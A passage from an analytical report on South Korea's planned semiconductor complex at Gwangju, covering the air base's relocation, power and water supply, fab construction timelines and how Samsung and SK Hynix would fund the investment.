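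The nearest thing to an official reply came on 30 October, when national security adviser Wi Sung-lac said that a broad agreement was almost complete and that there was no sign of the Americans refusing to go or holding out for concessions, Segye Ilbo reported. The presidential office described the issue as a matter of Korea's own budget. Wi had a strong incentive to sound confident, but denying a dispute during negotiations would be risky because Washington could confirm it the next day. Still, in mid-November Ahn was calling the base's relocation the biggest uncertainty in the southwestern project.

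After the Americans return their zones, the state still has to survey the ground for contamination and remove whatever it finds. Yoon said this had taken at least four to five years at returned US bases around Uijeongbu and Dongducheon, north of Seoul. At that speed, land returned in mid-2028 would be ready between mid-2032 and mid-2033. Even if the Americans had handed it over in December 2026, four years of work would have run past June 2030. Gwangju may be cleaner than those bases, or dirtier, because jet fuel often pollutes airfields. Either way, the government can't sensibly plan to put the first fab on land the Americans have used.

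It intends to start elsewhere, on about 630,000 pyeong (2.1 million square metres) that includes land the air force had set aside for an ammunition depot but does not use. That is enough for one to three fabs of the usual size. Korea Land & Housing Corporation is already surveying and designing the complex, and the aim is to begin groundworks in early 2027, while the jets are still flying. If the American zones lie outside this first area, a slow clean-up will delay only the later fabs. If they overlap with it, the builders will have less land to start on and may have to rearrange the first plots.

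### Electricity for four fabs

Kim Sung-whan, the climate and energy minister, said on the day of the announcement that the four fabs would need about 6.3 gigawatts of power, according to 이 (2026), in *[메가프로젝트] 기후장관 "서남권 반도체 공장에 전력 6.3GW·용수 65만톤 적기 공급*. That is nearly 1.6 gigawatts each. The two complexes at Yongin are to get 15 gigawatts between them. Officials and reporters were still using the 6.3-gigawatt figure in October, but it is best read as a planning estimate because neither company had said what its fabs would make.

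At first, the estimate had little detailed planning behind it. On 1 July, 김 (2026) wrote in *서남권 800조 반도체 5년내 조성?* that the plans for power and water set only a general direction, and that drawing up such plans for Yongin had taken at least two years. Officials moved much faster at Gwangju. The ministry convened a working group with KEPCO, the chipmakers and local governments in late July, and the parties signed the first supply agreement on 12 August.

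Under the terms set out in 한, KEPCO will build a substation inside the complex and a line to it that branches off the existing one between Sinjangseong and Singwangju. These are due to deliver about 3 gigawatts from 2029. A second line and substation will later raise the total to 6 gigawatts or more, but the parties have not yet settled the route. The regional government promised to help with permits. The parties will split the cost of the first phase in proportion to use, and the state budget may cover some of the companies' share.

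KEPCO's chief executive, Kim Dong-cheol, told a National Assembly audit in October that the utility's share of the grid cost was under 20% and that Samsung and SK Hynix would cover the rest, according to 안 (2026), in *[2026 국감]호남 반도체, 전력망 비용은 삼전·하닉 몫?*. KEPCO is heavily in debt and had asked the two companies to prepay 25 trillion won of electricity bills, but they refused. Because the companies are paying for most of the first phase, KEPCO's finances are less likely to delay the power line.

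The branch line is also the best reason to believe the 2029 date. Long new transmission lines in South Korea tend to run late because towns and landowners along the route object, and a branch off an existing line affects far fewer of them. To save time on paperwork, the ministry and KEPCO also finished talks in August on exempting the line from the preliminary feasibility study, an economic review that large public projects normally have to pass, Segye Ilbo reported.

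KEPCO hoped to sign an agreement for the second phase by the end of 2026. It told the Assembly that the whole complex would need at least two substations and at least two routes at 345 kilovolts, a standard voltage for Korea's main lines (이, 2026, *호남 반도체 산단 6GW 전력공급 협약 연내 추진…용인 9GW는 내년*). KEPCO will probably also connect the second line to the existing network and look first at land along national roads and rivers to limit delays. The first 3 gigawatts would run almost two complete fabs, so the June 2030 date does not depend on the second phase.

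The agreement has been signed, but the power line is still far from operating. 황 (2026), in *한전, 호남 반도체 산단 전력망 연내 6GW 확정 추진⋯용인도 내년 완료*, warns that completion dates will depend on permits and on progress with the fabs, because KEPCO plans to fit its construction to the chipmakers' schedules. But the chipmakers want definite power and water plans first, according to 권's industry source, so each side is partly waiting for the other. The August agreement eases this problem for the first 3 gigawatts, since the companies have accepted most of the cost and would lose money if the line stood idle.

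Gwangju is supposed to have live power less than two and a half years after its agreement, but Yongin is a discouraging precedent. SK Hynix's complex there got its first supply agreement in 2021, and the company was still building the first fab there in October 2026. State-owned land and a short power line should save time at Gwangju, but nobody has yet built a Korean fab complex from nothing that quickly.

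### Is local renewable power an advantage?

Officials often present Honam's solar and wind power as a reason to build there. Park (2026), in *Chonnam National University positions itself as key partner*, says the region has the country's largest renewable energy infrastructure and generates 170% of the electricity it uses. Kim Sung-whan wants the chipmakers to use that surplus locally instead of having KEPCO send it to the Seoul area.

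The surplus is too small for four fabs. If they drew 6.3 gigawatts all year, they would use about 55 terawatt-hours. A surplus of 70% would cover that only if the region now used about 79 terawatt-hours a year, roughly a seventh of all the electricity South Korea uses. Honam, here meaning Gwangju and South Jeolla, has only about 6% of the country's people, and even with its steelworks and petrochemical plants it can't plausibly use that much. The surplus may well cover the first fab or two, although the data centres planned for the southwest will also need some of it.

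Not all of that surplus is renewable, since South Jeolla also has a large nuclear plant at Yeonggwang. Solar panels in Korea average about 15% of their rated output over a year. Supplying 6.3 gigawatts from solar alone would take about 42 gigawatts of panels, more than the whole country had in 2025, and enough batteries to run the fabs through every night and cloudy week. Offshore wind would reduce the number of panels needed but would not remove the need for backup. The government evidently agrees, since its August plan, as 박 describes it, combines renewables with storage, gas-fired plants and cogeneration, which produces heat and electricity together.

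A better argument for Honam is that Gwangju is close to power stations, so it needs fewer long transmission lines than the Seoul area and can draw on the surplus before anyone builds new capacity. Kim Sung-whan also wants electricity prices to vary by region. If that makes power cheaper near where it is generated, the chipmakers will benefit for as long as they operate there. To satisfy customers who want clean electricity, though, the companies would have to buy it under contract, because the grid will also deliver nuclear and gas power.

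### Water

The complex would need up to 650,000 tonnes of water a day. South Korea's public supply delivers roughly 300 litres per person per day, so the same amount would serve more than two million people, compared with the city of Gwangju's population of about 1.4 million.

The government plans to secure the full amount by 2030 from treated sewage and from the Dongbok, Juam and Naju dams, with a first supply ready by the end of 2028. Dongbok and Juam are also the city's main sources of drinking water, and Gwangju came close to rationing during the 2022–2023 drought. If the fabs relied heavily on those two reservoirs, another drought would force the city to choose between supplying households and supplying its largest employers. Sewage is a steadier source because people keep producing it in dry years, but it needs more treatment before a fab can use it.

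The first fab's share of the estimate is more manageable, at about 160,000 tonnes of water a day at full capacity and less while the company is still installing equipment. Production could start despite a small shortfall in 2030, but not without the pipeline.

### Workers

The four fabs will need more than 23,000 skilled people, and Park calls finding them the biggest remaining challenge. In January, Chonnam National University in Gwangju opened a packaging research centre with Amkor, where students train in a cleanroom on equipment Amkor donated. The university will spend about $430 million over five years on training and research, and in 2028 it plans to open a college with courses that industry helps design. Students who begin a four-year degree there in 2028 will graduate around the start of 2032, too late for the first fab's opening. Samsung and SK Hynix will have to staff the opening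 largely with engineers who move from their existing plants in the Seoul area and Cheongju, where both companies are also expanding.

### The chain of dates to June 2030

Under the regional government's timetable, which 이 reported in September, groundworks start in 2027, the first power and water arrive at the end of 2028, and first production follows in June 2030. The table adds the other dates and a judgement of how far each could slip without delaying production. Its figure for fab construction time comes from SK Hynix's schedule for M17, which allows about two years in a city where the company already has fabs.

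| Step | Target | What depends on it | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groundworks on the first 2.1 million square metres | Start in early 2027 | Foundations of the first fab | A few months, if the work takes about a year |
| Start of building on the first fab | No company date; mid-2028 at the latest | Everything below in the first fab | None after mid-2028 |
| Aircraft leave | Mid-2028 (Lee's order) or by the end of 2028 (officials) | The rest of the site, and perhaps tall structures in the first area | None if height limits apply to the first fab |
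| First power, about 3 gigawatts, and first water | End of 2028; KEPCO has power "from 2029" | Cleanroom and equipment | Six months to a year |
| First fab completed | 2029 | Equipment, testing and first wafers | None if it slips into 2030 |
| First production | June 2030 | | |
| Second 3 gigawatts | No firm date | Later fabs | Not needed for June 2030 |
| Return and clean-up of US zones | No date; clean-up took four to five years elsewhere | Later fabs | Not needed for June 2030, if outside the first area |
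| New base at Muan | End of 2032 | Permanent home for the fighter wing | Not needed for June 2030, if dispersal works |

The construction start date has the least slack. Allowing two years to build, work must start by June 2028 for production in June 2030, and even that is late, because wafers take months to process and the first ones would have to enter the fab by about March 2030. If construction starts at the end of 2028, production moves to the end of 2030 or later. Power and water are less urgent, because the fab does not need large amounts of either until workers switch on the cleanroom and begin installing equipment, probably in the second half of 2029. A six-month delay in supplying them would be uncomfortable but would not necessarily postpone production, while a delay of more than a year would.

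The flight safety zone determines whether the jets could delay the first fab, because fabs are tall and the cranes that build them are taller. If the rules for an active runway keep cranes out of the first area, construction can't begin until the aircraft have gone, and the six months between the deadline Lee ordered and the officials' "within 2028" would delay the first chips by the same amount. If the air force can exempt that area or close the runway early, construction could start in the first half of 2028, leaving a little spare time in the schedule. The presidential office wants the land ready so that a company can start building as soon as it decides to invest.

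The companies will make that decision, and the official timetable gives no date for it. A board would have to approve the first fab by early 2028 for construction to start that summer. Samsung and SK Hynix have more than a year to do so, but the presidential official said in August that the companies would announce their own timing once the land was secure. If that means waiting for the last aircraft to leave, they will miss the June 2030 target.

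The government hoped to pass a special law by the end of 2026 to speed up permits and environmental reviews. Such a law could save months on the steps that officials control, but it would do little to address the concern experts raised with Chiang in July about whether land, power, water, workers and suppliers can all be developed in parallel. The slowest of these would determine the completion date, and nearly all of them are scheduled to be ready within about a year of one another.

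The later fabs need the runway, the second power line and perhaps the American zones, so a long clean-up or a failed dispersal would delay them most. If the air force had to stay until Muan opened, most of the site would remain closed until 2033. The first area could still hold one fab, possibly two, but construction on the rest of both companies' plots would have to wait.

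## Building and equipping a fab: the lines already under way near Seoul and in Cheongju

A memory maker takes about two years from breaking ground on a fab to opening its first cleanroom, and most of another year to start producing wafers in volume. Samsung and SK Hynix have fabs at almost every stage of that process near Seoul and in Cheongju. At the pace of SK Hynix's newest fab, a Gwangju fab would have to break ground in the second half of 2027 to produce chips in June 2030.

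### From ground-breaking to full output

Builders begin with piles and a thick concrete base, which keep the finished fab from vibrating. They started this groundwork for the second half of SK Hynix's first Yongin fab, Y1, in April 2026 and planned to start on the main structure in August, according to The Asia Business Daily's *SK hynix to Begin Construction of Phase 2 of Yongin Fab 1*.

The frame takes much longer. Y1 has 14 storeys above ground but is as tall as a 50-storey block of flats, because a production floor needs space for air ducts above the machines and for pumps and pipes below them. *SK Hynix races to open Yongin triple-deck fab in 2027* (Han, 2026) reported that SK Hynix is stacking three production levels in the building. Older fabs have one production level, so they need more land for the same cleanroom area.

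While the frame goes up, other crews build the plants that supply water and cooling and treat the waste. In early November 2026, the first half of Y1 was 85.58% complete, according to *골조 끝낸 SK하이닉스 용인 1기 팹, 내년 4분기 첫 양산…'트리니티팹'도 베일 벗었다* (이, 2026). Builders had finished the frame and were testing the wastewater plant and the underground reservoir. The central utility building was about 90% complete.

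Next, contractors seal the cleanroom, fit its filters, and run pipes and cables to where the machines will stand. Suppliers' contract announcements show the order of this work at P5, Samsung's fifth fab at Pyeongtaek. Shinsung E&G won an order for cleanroom products in July 2026, Hanyang ENG won one for piping in September, and Shinbo won one for electrical work in October. On 7 December STI disclosed a contract worth 96.5 billion won, probably for the central system that pipes chemicals to each machine. Chipmakers usually order that system before the machines that print, deposit and etch the circuits, according to *삼성전자 평택 P5 '속도전'…건설 넘어 생산설비 발주 시동* (박, 2026).

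Those machines cost far more than the plumbing. In July, *삼성 평택 5공장, 10조+α 반도체 장비 발주 임박* (권, 2026) reported that the first big equipment order for P5 looked likely to exceed ten trillion won. That is over a hundred times the value of the STI contract. Engineers have to position each machine, connect it, and run test wafers through it before using it for production.

SK Hynix plans to open Y1's first cleanroom in February 2027 and expects the first volume wafers in the fourth quarter, eight to ten months later. Some people in the industry had treated the two dates as one, which makes a fab look most of a year closer to production than it is. Y1's builders broke ground on 24 February 2025, so it should take 31 to 34 months to get from groundbreaking to volume wafers.

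A new fab's early wafers contain many faulty chips. Engineers trace the faults to particular machines or steps and correct them, which raises the yield, the share of chips that work. This goes faster if the fab starts with a manufacturing process that already works in an older one, but neither company publishes its yields, so outsiders can't say how many months it takes.

Y1 will have two shells and six cleanrooms, but SK Hynix could announce its opening in 2027 with only one cleanroom built. The second shell should be finished in June 2028, and the company has set aside money to build the other five cleanrooms through the end of 2030.

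### Samsung at Pyeongtaek

P5 is Samsung's next large source of additional memory chips. The company started laying the plant's foundations but stopped in early 2024, after a slump in memory sales. In November 2025 it decided to build the shell and aim to start operating the plant in 2028.

By July 2026 the frame was going up. 권 reported that Samsung had almost finished choosing equipment suppliers for the first production line, was already working on the second, and would place orders soon. Five months later, 박 expected the main orders in April or May 2027. Either the July report was premature or Samsung chooses its suppliers long before it signs the contracts. The construction schedule has since moved up, and Samsung has been discussing with suppliers whether to bring in the first machines in May or June 2027 instead of July or August. If P5 then takes about as long to reach volume production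 as SK Hynix expects for Y1, it will produce its first volume wafers early in 2028.

Samsung is also building P5-2 to the same design, which saves time on drawings and checks. Samsung C&T, the group's construction company, used to build office blocks for the chip business too, but now leaves those to other contractors so it can concentrate on fabs. This is a sign that experienced fab builders are already stretched.

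Neither Samsung nor SK Hynix has published a monthly wafer capacity for any of its new fabs. DoNews' *三星提前半年启动平泽P5 Fab 2晶圆厂建设* (2026) gives P5-2 a capacity of 200,000 to 300,000 wafers a month, with production from 2029, and reports that Samsung started preparatory work in June 2026, half a year early. DoNews labels the item as AI-generated, so the capacity is only a rough guide to scale.

### Samsung's Yongin complex, and its complaint

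Samsung is still waiting for land it can build on at Yongin. Korea Land & Housing Corporation, the state company preparing the site, had chosen a contractor for the first section and was to start work in October 2026, two months ahead of plan, according to 이 (2026), *삼성 360조 용인 반도체 단지 '첫삽'···2029년 첫 팹 가동*. Samsung aims to start building the first of six fabs in 2028 and to have it running in October 2029.

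In July, Samsung brought the opening date forward from 2030 or 2031, according to 조 (2026), in *삼성 "용인 반도체공장 첫 팹 1~2년 앞당겨 2029년 가동" [용인 반도체도 속도전]*. An industry official quoted in The Korea Times' *Samsung Electronics to bring forward opening of 1st Yongin chip plant* (2026) attributed the change to rapidly growing demand for AI chips.

On 11 August Kim Yong-kwan, the president in charge of strategy at Samsung's chip division, said of the work at Yongin, "I think it is still slow", and asked for more government support for an all-out push, as 이 reported. Samsung's own dates support his complaint, though a company that wants government help has every reason to make one. Even if building starts in January 2028, that leaves only 21 months until October 2029, and SK Hynix needs 24 months at Y1 just to open a cleanroom. Samsung is more likely to start its first machines in October 2029 than to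 ship wafers in volume by then, and it will miss even that date if it gets the land late.

### SK Hynix in Cheongju and at Yongin

SK Hynix's quickest recent fab is M15X in Cheongju. The board approved it in April 2024, when demand for HBM was growing faster than the company's DRAM capacity and Y1 was still three years away. SK Hynix budgeted 5.3 trillion won for the building and more than 20 trillion won including equipment. It planned to finish in 19 months and opened the cleanroom slightly early, in October 2025. M15X is smaller than the Yongin fabs, and nobody had to prepare a new industrial site for it because it stands beside M15, where SK Hynix was already adding equipment to make the vertical connections that HBM needs.

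SK Hynix will start building M17, its next Cheongju fab, in February 2027 and open the first cleanroom there in December 2028, according to TweakTown's *SK hynix approves $38.1 billion investment in two new fabs*. M17 will have about 680,000 square metres of floor space, and Y2, the second Yongin fab, will have about 1.1 million.

SK Hynix will start building Y2 in July 2027 and open its first cleanroom in June 2029, according to *SK하이닉스, 용인 Y2·청주 M17에 54조원 투자* (권, 2026). The company will spread the 35.2 trillion won its board has approved over the period to October 2031. By August 2026, the power and water systems that Yongin needs for both Y1 and Y2 were 99% complete, so Y2 should avoid the problems that delayed Y1.

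| Fab | Product | Construction starts | First opening | Change of date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Samsung P5, Pyeongtaek | Memory; split not stated | Shell approved November 2025 | First machines mid-2027; operation 2028 | Machines may arrive two months early |
| Samsung P5-2, Pyeongtaek | Not stated | Preparatory work June 2026 | Production 2029 | Work began half a year early |
| Samsung's first Yongin fab | Memory and contract chipmaking planned for the complex | 2028 | October 2029 | Was 2030–2031 |
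| SK Hynix M15X, Cheongju | DRAM, including HBM | April 2024 | Cleanroom October 2025 | About a month early |
| SK Hynix Y1, Yongin | DRAM, including HBM | February 2025 | Cleanroom February 2027; volume wafers in the fourth quarter | Cleanroom was May 2027; production was originally 2024 |
| SK Hynix M17, Cheongju | NAND | February 2027 | Cleanroom December 2028 | None announced |
| SK Hynix Y2, Yongin | DRAM, including HBM | July 2027 | Cleanroom June 2029 | Part of a cluster brought forward by 12 years |

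### How the Yongin promise of 2019 turned out

SK Hynix's Yongin cluster offers the most complete evidence so far of how a promise like the one for Gwangju turns out. It too began as a plan for several memory fabs on a site without industrial power or water. In February 2019, SK Hynix promised to build four fabs once the site was ready, which it expected in 2022 (SK Hynix, 2019). The Elec reported that the first fab was due for construction in 2022 and full production in 2024.

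| Milestone | Original date | Date set in 2024 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Site ready | 2022 | | Site works began in June 2023; most will finish around October 2027 |
| Ground-breaking on Y1 | 2022 | March 2025 | 24 February 2025 |
| Y1's first cleanroom | | May 2027 | February 2027, on the current plan |
| Volume production | 2024 | | Fourth quarter of 2027, on the current plan |

Y1 is about three years late, and the whole delay came before construction began. KED Global reported in March 2024 that permits had held up the project from 2019 until 2022, when the government, local authorities and companies reached an agreement. The developer needed approval to use farmland and mountain land, and had to compensate the owners and check the ground for cultural remains. It also needed a water supply, and the city of Yeoju, which the pipe had to cross, withheld its consent until late 2022.

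The Asia Business Daily's *Chairman Chey Tae-won Visits Yongin Semiconductor Cluster* reported that site preparation was finally under way in June 2023. The Korea Herald reported that in July 2024 the board approved about 9.4 trillion won for Y1 and its business facilities, and planned to break ground in March 2025 and finish in May 2027.

SK Hynix has beaten both of those dates so far. Yongin City approved construction on 21 February 2025, earlier than planned, and builders started three days later, according to The Asia Business Daily's *SK Hynix Breaks Ground on Phase 1 Fab at Yongin Cluster*. A year later, the company brought the date for its first cleanroom forward by three months. Its dates have been reliable only after it had land, permits and a board decision.

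Under the newest promise to finish all four Yongin fabs by 2033, SK Hynix plans to have only the first cleanroom of the fourth fab ready by then. 권 found on a visit in November that the company will add the remaining cleanrooms and equipment later, as the market requires.

### What that record means for Gwangju

Two years after ground-breaking, a fab has an open cleanroom but is not yet producing chips. At Y1's pace, builders would have to break ground at Gwangju between August and November 2027 to reach volume production in June 2030. That is within a year of the first groundworks at the air base and well before the jets leave. A fab started in mid-2028 would reach volume production between January and April 2031.

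Korean companies have built faster than that. Samsung broke ground on its first Pyeongtaek fab in May 2015 and began volume production 26 months later, in July 2017. At that pace, it could break ground at Gwangju as late as April 2028 and still meet the target. But fabs have grown larger and more complicated since 2015, and SK Hynix plans to take longer at Yongin even though it is in a hurry. The government might also count a small batch from a partly equipped line as first production, which would meet the target date without adding much memory.

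The comparison with Yongin is weaker for the period before construction. Gwangju has state-owned land and a short first power line, and officials can move faster than they did in 2019. President Lee said in a speech that the province and the city of Asan cut the time for permits to a third at Samsung's new packaging plant in Onyang (박, 2026, *이재용 "온양, 최첨단 HBM 거점으로"…공장 가동 1년 앞당긴다*). But Onyang was already a Samsung site, while a fighter wing has to leave the Gwangju site.

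Samsung's Yongin complex is more like Gwangju in that the same state corporation is preparing both as national complexes. The government announced it in March 2023, and site works began about three and a half years later. At Gwangju, they are supposed to begin less than a year after the announcement. Buying private land explains some of the time at Yongin, but probably not all of it.

If Gwangju were delayed as long as Y1 was, its first chips would come in 2033. That is probably too pessimistic, given who owns the land. A delay into 2031 seems much more likely, since it would take only a mid-2028 start and an ordinary construction schedule. Crews are another constraint, because a Gwangju fab would need many of the same specialists and machines as other projects. In 2028, Samsung expects to be building at Yongin and probably still at P5-2, while SK Hynix will be working on Y2 and M17.

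Ready land doesn't guarantee a fab either. Samsung's Pyeongtaek site had power and water, but the company stopped work on P5 there in 2024 because of a slump in the memory market. A similar slump in 2028 could stop work at Gwangju.

### Can Korea double its memory capacity by 2031?

The government said in June 2026 that it would help the two companies double memory capacity within five years. Yi's report of the announcement doesn't give a baseline or specify whether the target is measured in wafers, bits or cleanroom space. Chey Tae-won had already talked of doubling SK Hynix's capacity within five years, according to 권 (2026), in *[르포] "3년 걸릴 줄 알았는데 벌써 여기까지"…600조 쏟아붓는 SK하이닉스 용인*. The government may have extended that company's goal to the whole country without working out the figures.

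Industry estimates from 2025 put Samsung's DRAM capacity at around 650,000 wafers a month and SK Hynix's at around 500,000, with about a third of SK Hynix's capacity in China. That leaves roughly a million wafers a month in Korea. Doubling that would take three to five more fabs of the size DoNews gives for P5-2.

Most of the increase would have to come from P5, P5-2 and Y1, because all three should be producing by 2029 and have time to fill up. Y2 and Samsung's first Yongin fab could add some output in 2030 and early 2031. M15X would also contribute, unless the baseline already includes it. M17 would count only towards a target that includes NAND, and it is in Cheongju, outside the capital region where the government said the doubling would happen. Gwangju could contribute at most a year of output from one partly equipped fab. Samsung and SK Hynix could therefore meet the target without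 the southwest, but only if both fill nearly everything they are building.

They have not promised to do that. On SK Hynix's third-quarter results call on 28 October, finance chief Kim Woo-hyun said the company would build shells early but open cleanrooms in stages, adjusting equipment deliveries and production increases to demand, according to 정 and 황 (2026), in *[IR] SK하닉 "신규 팹 건설 일정 앞당겨…클린룸, 단계별 오픈*. Samsung similarly told investors that month that it would secure cleanrooms in advance and bring in equipment flexibly. Samsung also expected the memory shortage to last into 2028, so for now both companies have good reason to install machines quickly. SK Hynix has warned that its accelerated schedule won't satisfy projected AI demand, according to Wang (2026), in *SK Hynix accelerates Yongin fab timeline by 12 years*. But a forecast for 2028 is of limited help with a target that falls in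 2031.

Some of the new space will also replace capacity that the companies lose when they convert old cleanrooms to newer DRAM. Each new generation takes more steps to make, so a converted cleanroom usually processes fewer wafers. Kim told investors that the new fabs are partly for such conversions, and that it is getting harder to raise output by shrinking the circuits.

The target could be much easier to meet if it counts bits instead of wafers. If bits per wafer rose 10% a year, the same number of wafers would yield about 60% more bits after five years, and the companies would need only about a quarter more wafers to double their output. Making more HBM would have the opposite effect. SK Hynix estimated in 2024 that HBM requires at least twice the production capacity of ordinary DRAM for the same output. If Korea doubled its DRAM wafers and used all the extra ones for HBM, with no gain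 in bits per wafer, its output in bits would rise by no more than half.

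## Paying for the fabs

Samsung and SK Hynix are to pay for the four Gwangju fabs themselves, with state help on infrastructure, research and tax. Both could afford the fabs from what they earn at 2026 memory prices, but also paying for everything else they have promised would be hard unless prices stay high for years. They don't have to commit the full 800 trillion won now, because most of it is for equipment, which they can buy years after the buildings are finished or not buy at all.

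### What the state contributes

On 30 June the industry ministry told a meeting in Gwangju that national and local budgets would cover up to 100% of the cost of the complex's infrastructure, including power and water. It also promised companies and their workers tax breaks that vary by region, according to *메가특구 지정해 규제 풀고 인프라 구축 비용 100% 지원* (박 and 이, 2026). But by October, KEPCO expected Samsung and SK Hynix to bear more than 80% of the grid cost. The state may still take over part of their share, but it has not said how much.

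The government plans to spend 6 trillion won over four years on the complex, according to *美, 호남 반도체 클러스터 지목…'과잉생산 관세' 韓 산업계 새 변수* (박, 권 and 황, 2026). That is less than 1% of what the companies have promised, and it probably includes the infrastructure money, so the two shouldn't be added together. The government also promised more than 30 trillion won over 15 years for next-generation chips, or about 2 trillion a year for the whole industry. The American law firm Foley & Lardner, in *Seoul Bets Big*, describes that money as support for everything from chip design to packaging, so little of it may reach memory fabs.

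The tax credit is likely to be worth far more than either sum. Since 2025, large companies in South Korea have been able to cut their tax bill by 20% of what they spend on chipmaking equipment. The credit generally doesn't cover land and buildings. SK Hynix already benefits from credits of this kind. Its *Prospectus* (2026) for its American share sale puts its effective tax rate for 2024 at 17.1% and gives credits on capital spending as the main reason this was below the statutory rate. The statutory rate was about 26%, including local tax. The difference saved SK Hynix around 2.2 trillion won, a seventh of what it spent on plant and equipment that year.

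If four-fifths of the 800 trillion won is spent on equipment, an estimate based on SK Hynix's Yongin figures, a 20% tax credit would be worth up to about 125 trillion won. The real amount could be much lower. A minimum tax limits how much credit a company can use each year, a company making losses has no tax to subtract it from, and the National Assembly would have to keep the rate in force into the 2030s. But even half the maximum would exceed the 6 trillion and 30 trillion won combined.

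| Public support | Sum | Period | What it pays for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gwangju complex | 6 trillion won | Four years | Support for building the complex |
| Infrastructure promise | Up to 100% of costs, no total | None given | Power, water and other shared facilities; probably overlaps with the 6 trillion |
| Next-generation chips | More than 30 trillion won | 15 years | The whole chip industry |
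| Investment tax credit | 20% of eligible spending | Depends on renewal | Mainly equipment, at any Korean chip plant |
| Regional tax breaks | No rates given in June | None given | Companies and workers, by region |
| National Growth Fund | 150 trillion won | Five years from December 2025 | Loans and investment in AI, chips and other advanced industries |

The National Growth Fund raises half its money through state-guaranteed bonds and half from private investors. Its loans are cheaper than a bank's, but they are worth less to a company with plenty of cash. At the end of March 2026, SK Hynix had about 54 trillion won in cash and short-term investments and owed about 19 trillion. In June, Herald Business described net cash of 100 trillion won as within the company's reach.

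A change in ownership rules might help SK Hynix more. The company sits two levels below SK Group's holding company, and Korean law requires a company in that position to own all of any Korean subsidiary. So it can't put a fab into a subsidiary and sell a stake to outside investors. In December 2025 the government proposed lowering the requirement to 50% for advanced industries and linking the exemption to regional investment. Under that rule, SK Hynix could sell up to half of a Gwangju fab and lease it back, shifting some of the risk to investors. But its June plan still relies on operating cash flow.

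### What SK Hynix earns and spends

SK Hynix's finances have changed so fast that the promised investment looks reckless or modest depending on the year used for comparison. The figures in this table come from its prospectus.

| SK Hynix, trillion won | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | January–March 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 32.8 | 66.2 | 97.1 | 52.6 |
| Net profit | −9.1 | 19.8 | 42.9 | 40.3 |
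| Cash from operations | 4.3 | 29.8 | 53.4 | 26.3 |
| Capital spending | 8.3 | 15.9 | 27.5 | 7.7 |

Cash from operations is a better guide than profit to what the company can afford to build. Profit for early 2026 includes 17 trillion won of finance income, much of it probably from the rising value of its investment in Kioxia, the Japanese NAND maker. The company can't spend that gain on construction until it sells the investment.

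SK Hynix has not said how many years it will take to spend its 400 trillion won. When the government announced the plan, it wanted four fabs within five years, 김 reported. At that pace, SK Hynix would spend 80 trillion won a year at Gwangju, about 1.5 times its operating cash flow in 2025. Spread over ten years, the spending would be 40 trillion won a year, or about three-quarters of that cash flow. Over 15 years, the period in Samsung's filing, it would be 27 trillion won a year, about the same as SK Hynix's total capital spending in 2025. In the first quarter of 2026, the company's operations generated cash at an annual rate of 105 trillion won, which would cover even the five-year schedule.

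SK Hynix has other projects besides Gwangju, and has promised 1,100 trillion won across its Korean sites. Its own rule is that capital spending should average around 35% of sales over any three years. At the first quarter's rate of sales, that allows about 74 trillion won a year, so the full programme would take 15 years. To finish in ten, the company would need average sales of about 310 trillion won a year, more than three times its 2025 sales.

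TrendForce's market shares imply that SK Hynix's DRAM revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was about four times that of a year earlier. If all its sales stayed at four times the 2025 level, the 35% rule would allow about 136 trillion won of capital spending a year, and the company could pay for the whole programme in just over eight years. But nearly all of the growth came from higher prices, which can fall much faster than a company can finish a fab. In 2023 SK Hynix lost 9.1 trillion won, and its operations brought in only 4.3 trillion won in cash, about half of its already low capital spending.

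Other projects and shareholder payments compete for the same cash. Lee (2026) reports in *Samsung, SK caught in US chip tariff crossfire* that SK Hynix is building a $4 billion packaging and research site in Indiana. Its subsidiary Solidigm has dropped a plan for two NAND fabs in New York State that would have cost about $45 billion, and in October SK Hynix postponed a stock market listing for Solidigm. Dropping the New York fabs eases the budget for now, but the US government wants the Korean companies to build more in the US. An automated summary, Quartr's *SK hynix (000660) Registration filing summary*, lists about 100 trillion won of planned payments to shareholders. If that is right, SK Hynix plans to pay shareholders a quarter as much as it has promised to spend at Gwangju.

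### Samsung's budget

Samsung made an operating profit of 43.6 trillion won in 2025 and spent 52.7 trillion won on plant and equipment. If it spread its 400 trillion won for Gwangju evenly to 2040, it would spend about half as much there each year as it spent on all plant and equipment in 2025. According to Lee and Choi, the company planned to spend over $70 billion on capacity and research in 2026, or about 108 trillion won at June's exchange rate.

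Samsung could afford Gwangju alone on those numbers, and its DRAM revenue has since grown even faster than SK Hynix's. The whole programme in its June filing would be harder to fund, because it averages about 163 trillion won a year. That is about 50% more than the 2026 plan, even though the 2026 figure includes research. Samsung would have to raise its spending sharply and keep it high through at least one slump, which memory makers have rarely managed.

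Samsung also has businesses that SK Hynix lacks, such as phones and displays, and their profits help in a bad year for memory. That makes Samsung a little more likely to keep building through a slump, though it still stopped work on P5 in 2024.

### The American share sale

SK Hynix raised $26.5 billion, about 40 trillion won, by selling new shares in New York in July 2026, but none of it is for Gwangju. The board approved the sale on 24 June, five days before the southwestern plan became public, and earmarked the money for Yongin, a packaging plant in Cheongju and chipmaking machines (Lee, 2026, *SK hynix to raise up to $29.4 bil. via Nasdaq ADR offering*).

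SK Hynix sold American depositary receipts, certificates that a US bank issues against shares held in Korea. Each receipt cost $149 and represents a tenth of a share. The Korea Times' *SK hynix prices its mega US listing at $149 per share* (2026) called the listing the largest American debut by a foreign company, ahead of Alibaba's in 2014.

In the prospectus, SK Hynix planned to spend a further 26.6 trillion won on Y1, its first Yongin fab, and 18.9 trillion on the Cheongju packaging plant. It also planned to spend 11.9 trillion won by the end of 2027 on extreme ultraviolet scanners, which print the finest circuits. The total was 57.4 trillion won, about 17 trillion more than the share sale raised, so the company had to find the rest from operations or borrowing for projects already under way alone.

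SK Hynix can't easily repeat the share sale. Korean law requires SK Square, the SK Group company that is SK Hynix's largest shareholder, to keep at least 20% of its shares, so SK Hynix limited the offering to about 2.5% of its existing shares. A second sale of that size would require SK Square to buy shares as well, or the government to change the rule.

Raising money may not have been the main motive for the sale. Jing Jie Yu, an analyst quoted in Morningstar's *Forget SpaceX—SK Hynix's record US IPO tests the AI trade's hottest corner*, saw it mainly as a way to close the valuation gap between Korean and American memory makers. That fits the company's cash position. A higher share price would still help pay for Gwangju, because SK Hynix could raise more from each share it issued, but the 20% rule limits how much it can benefit from this.

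### The cost of one fab

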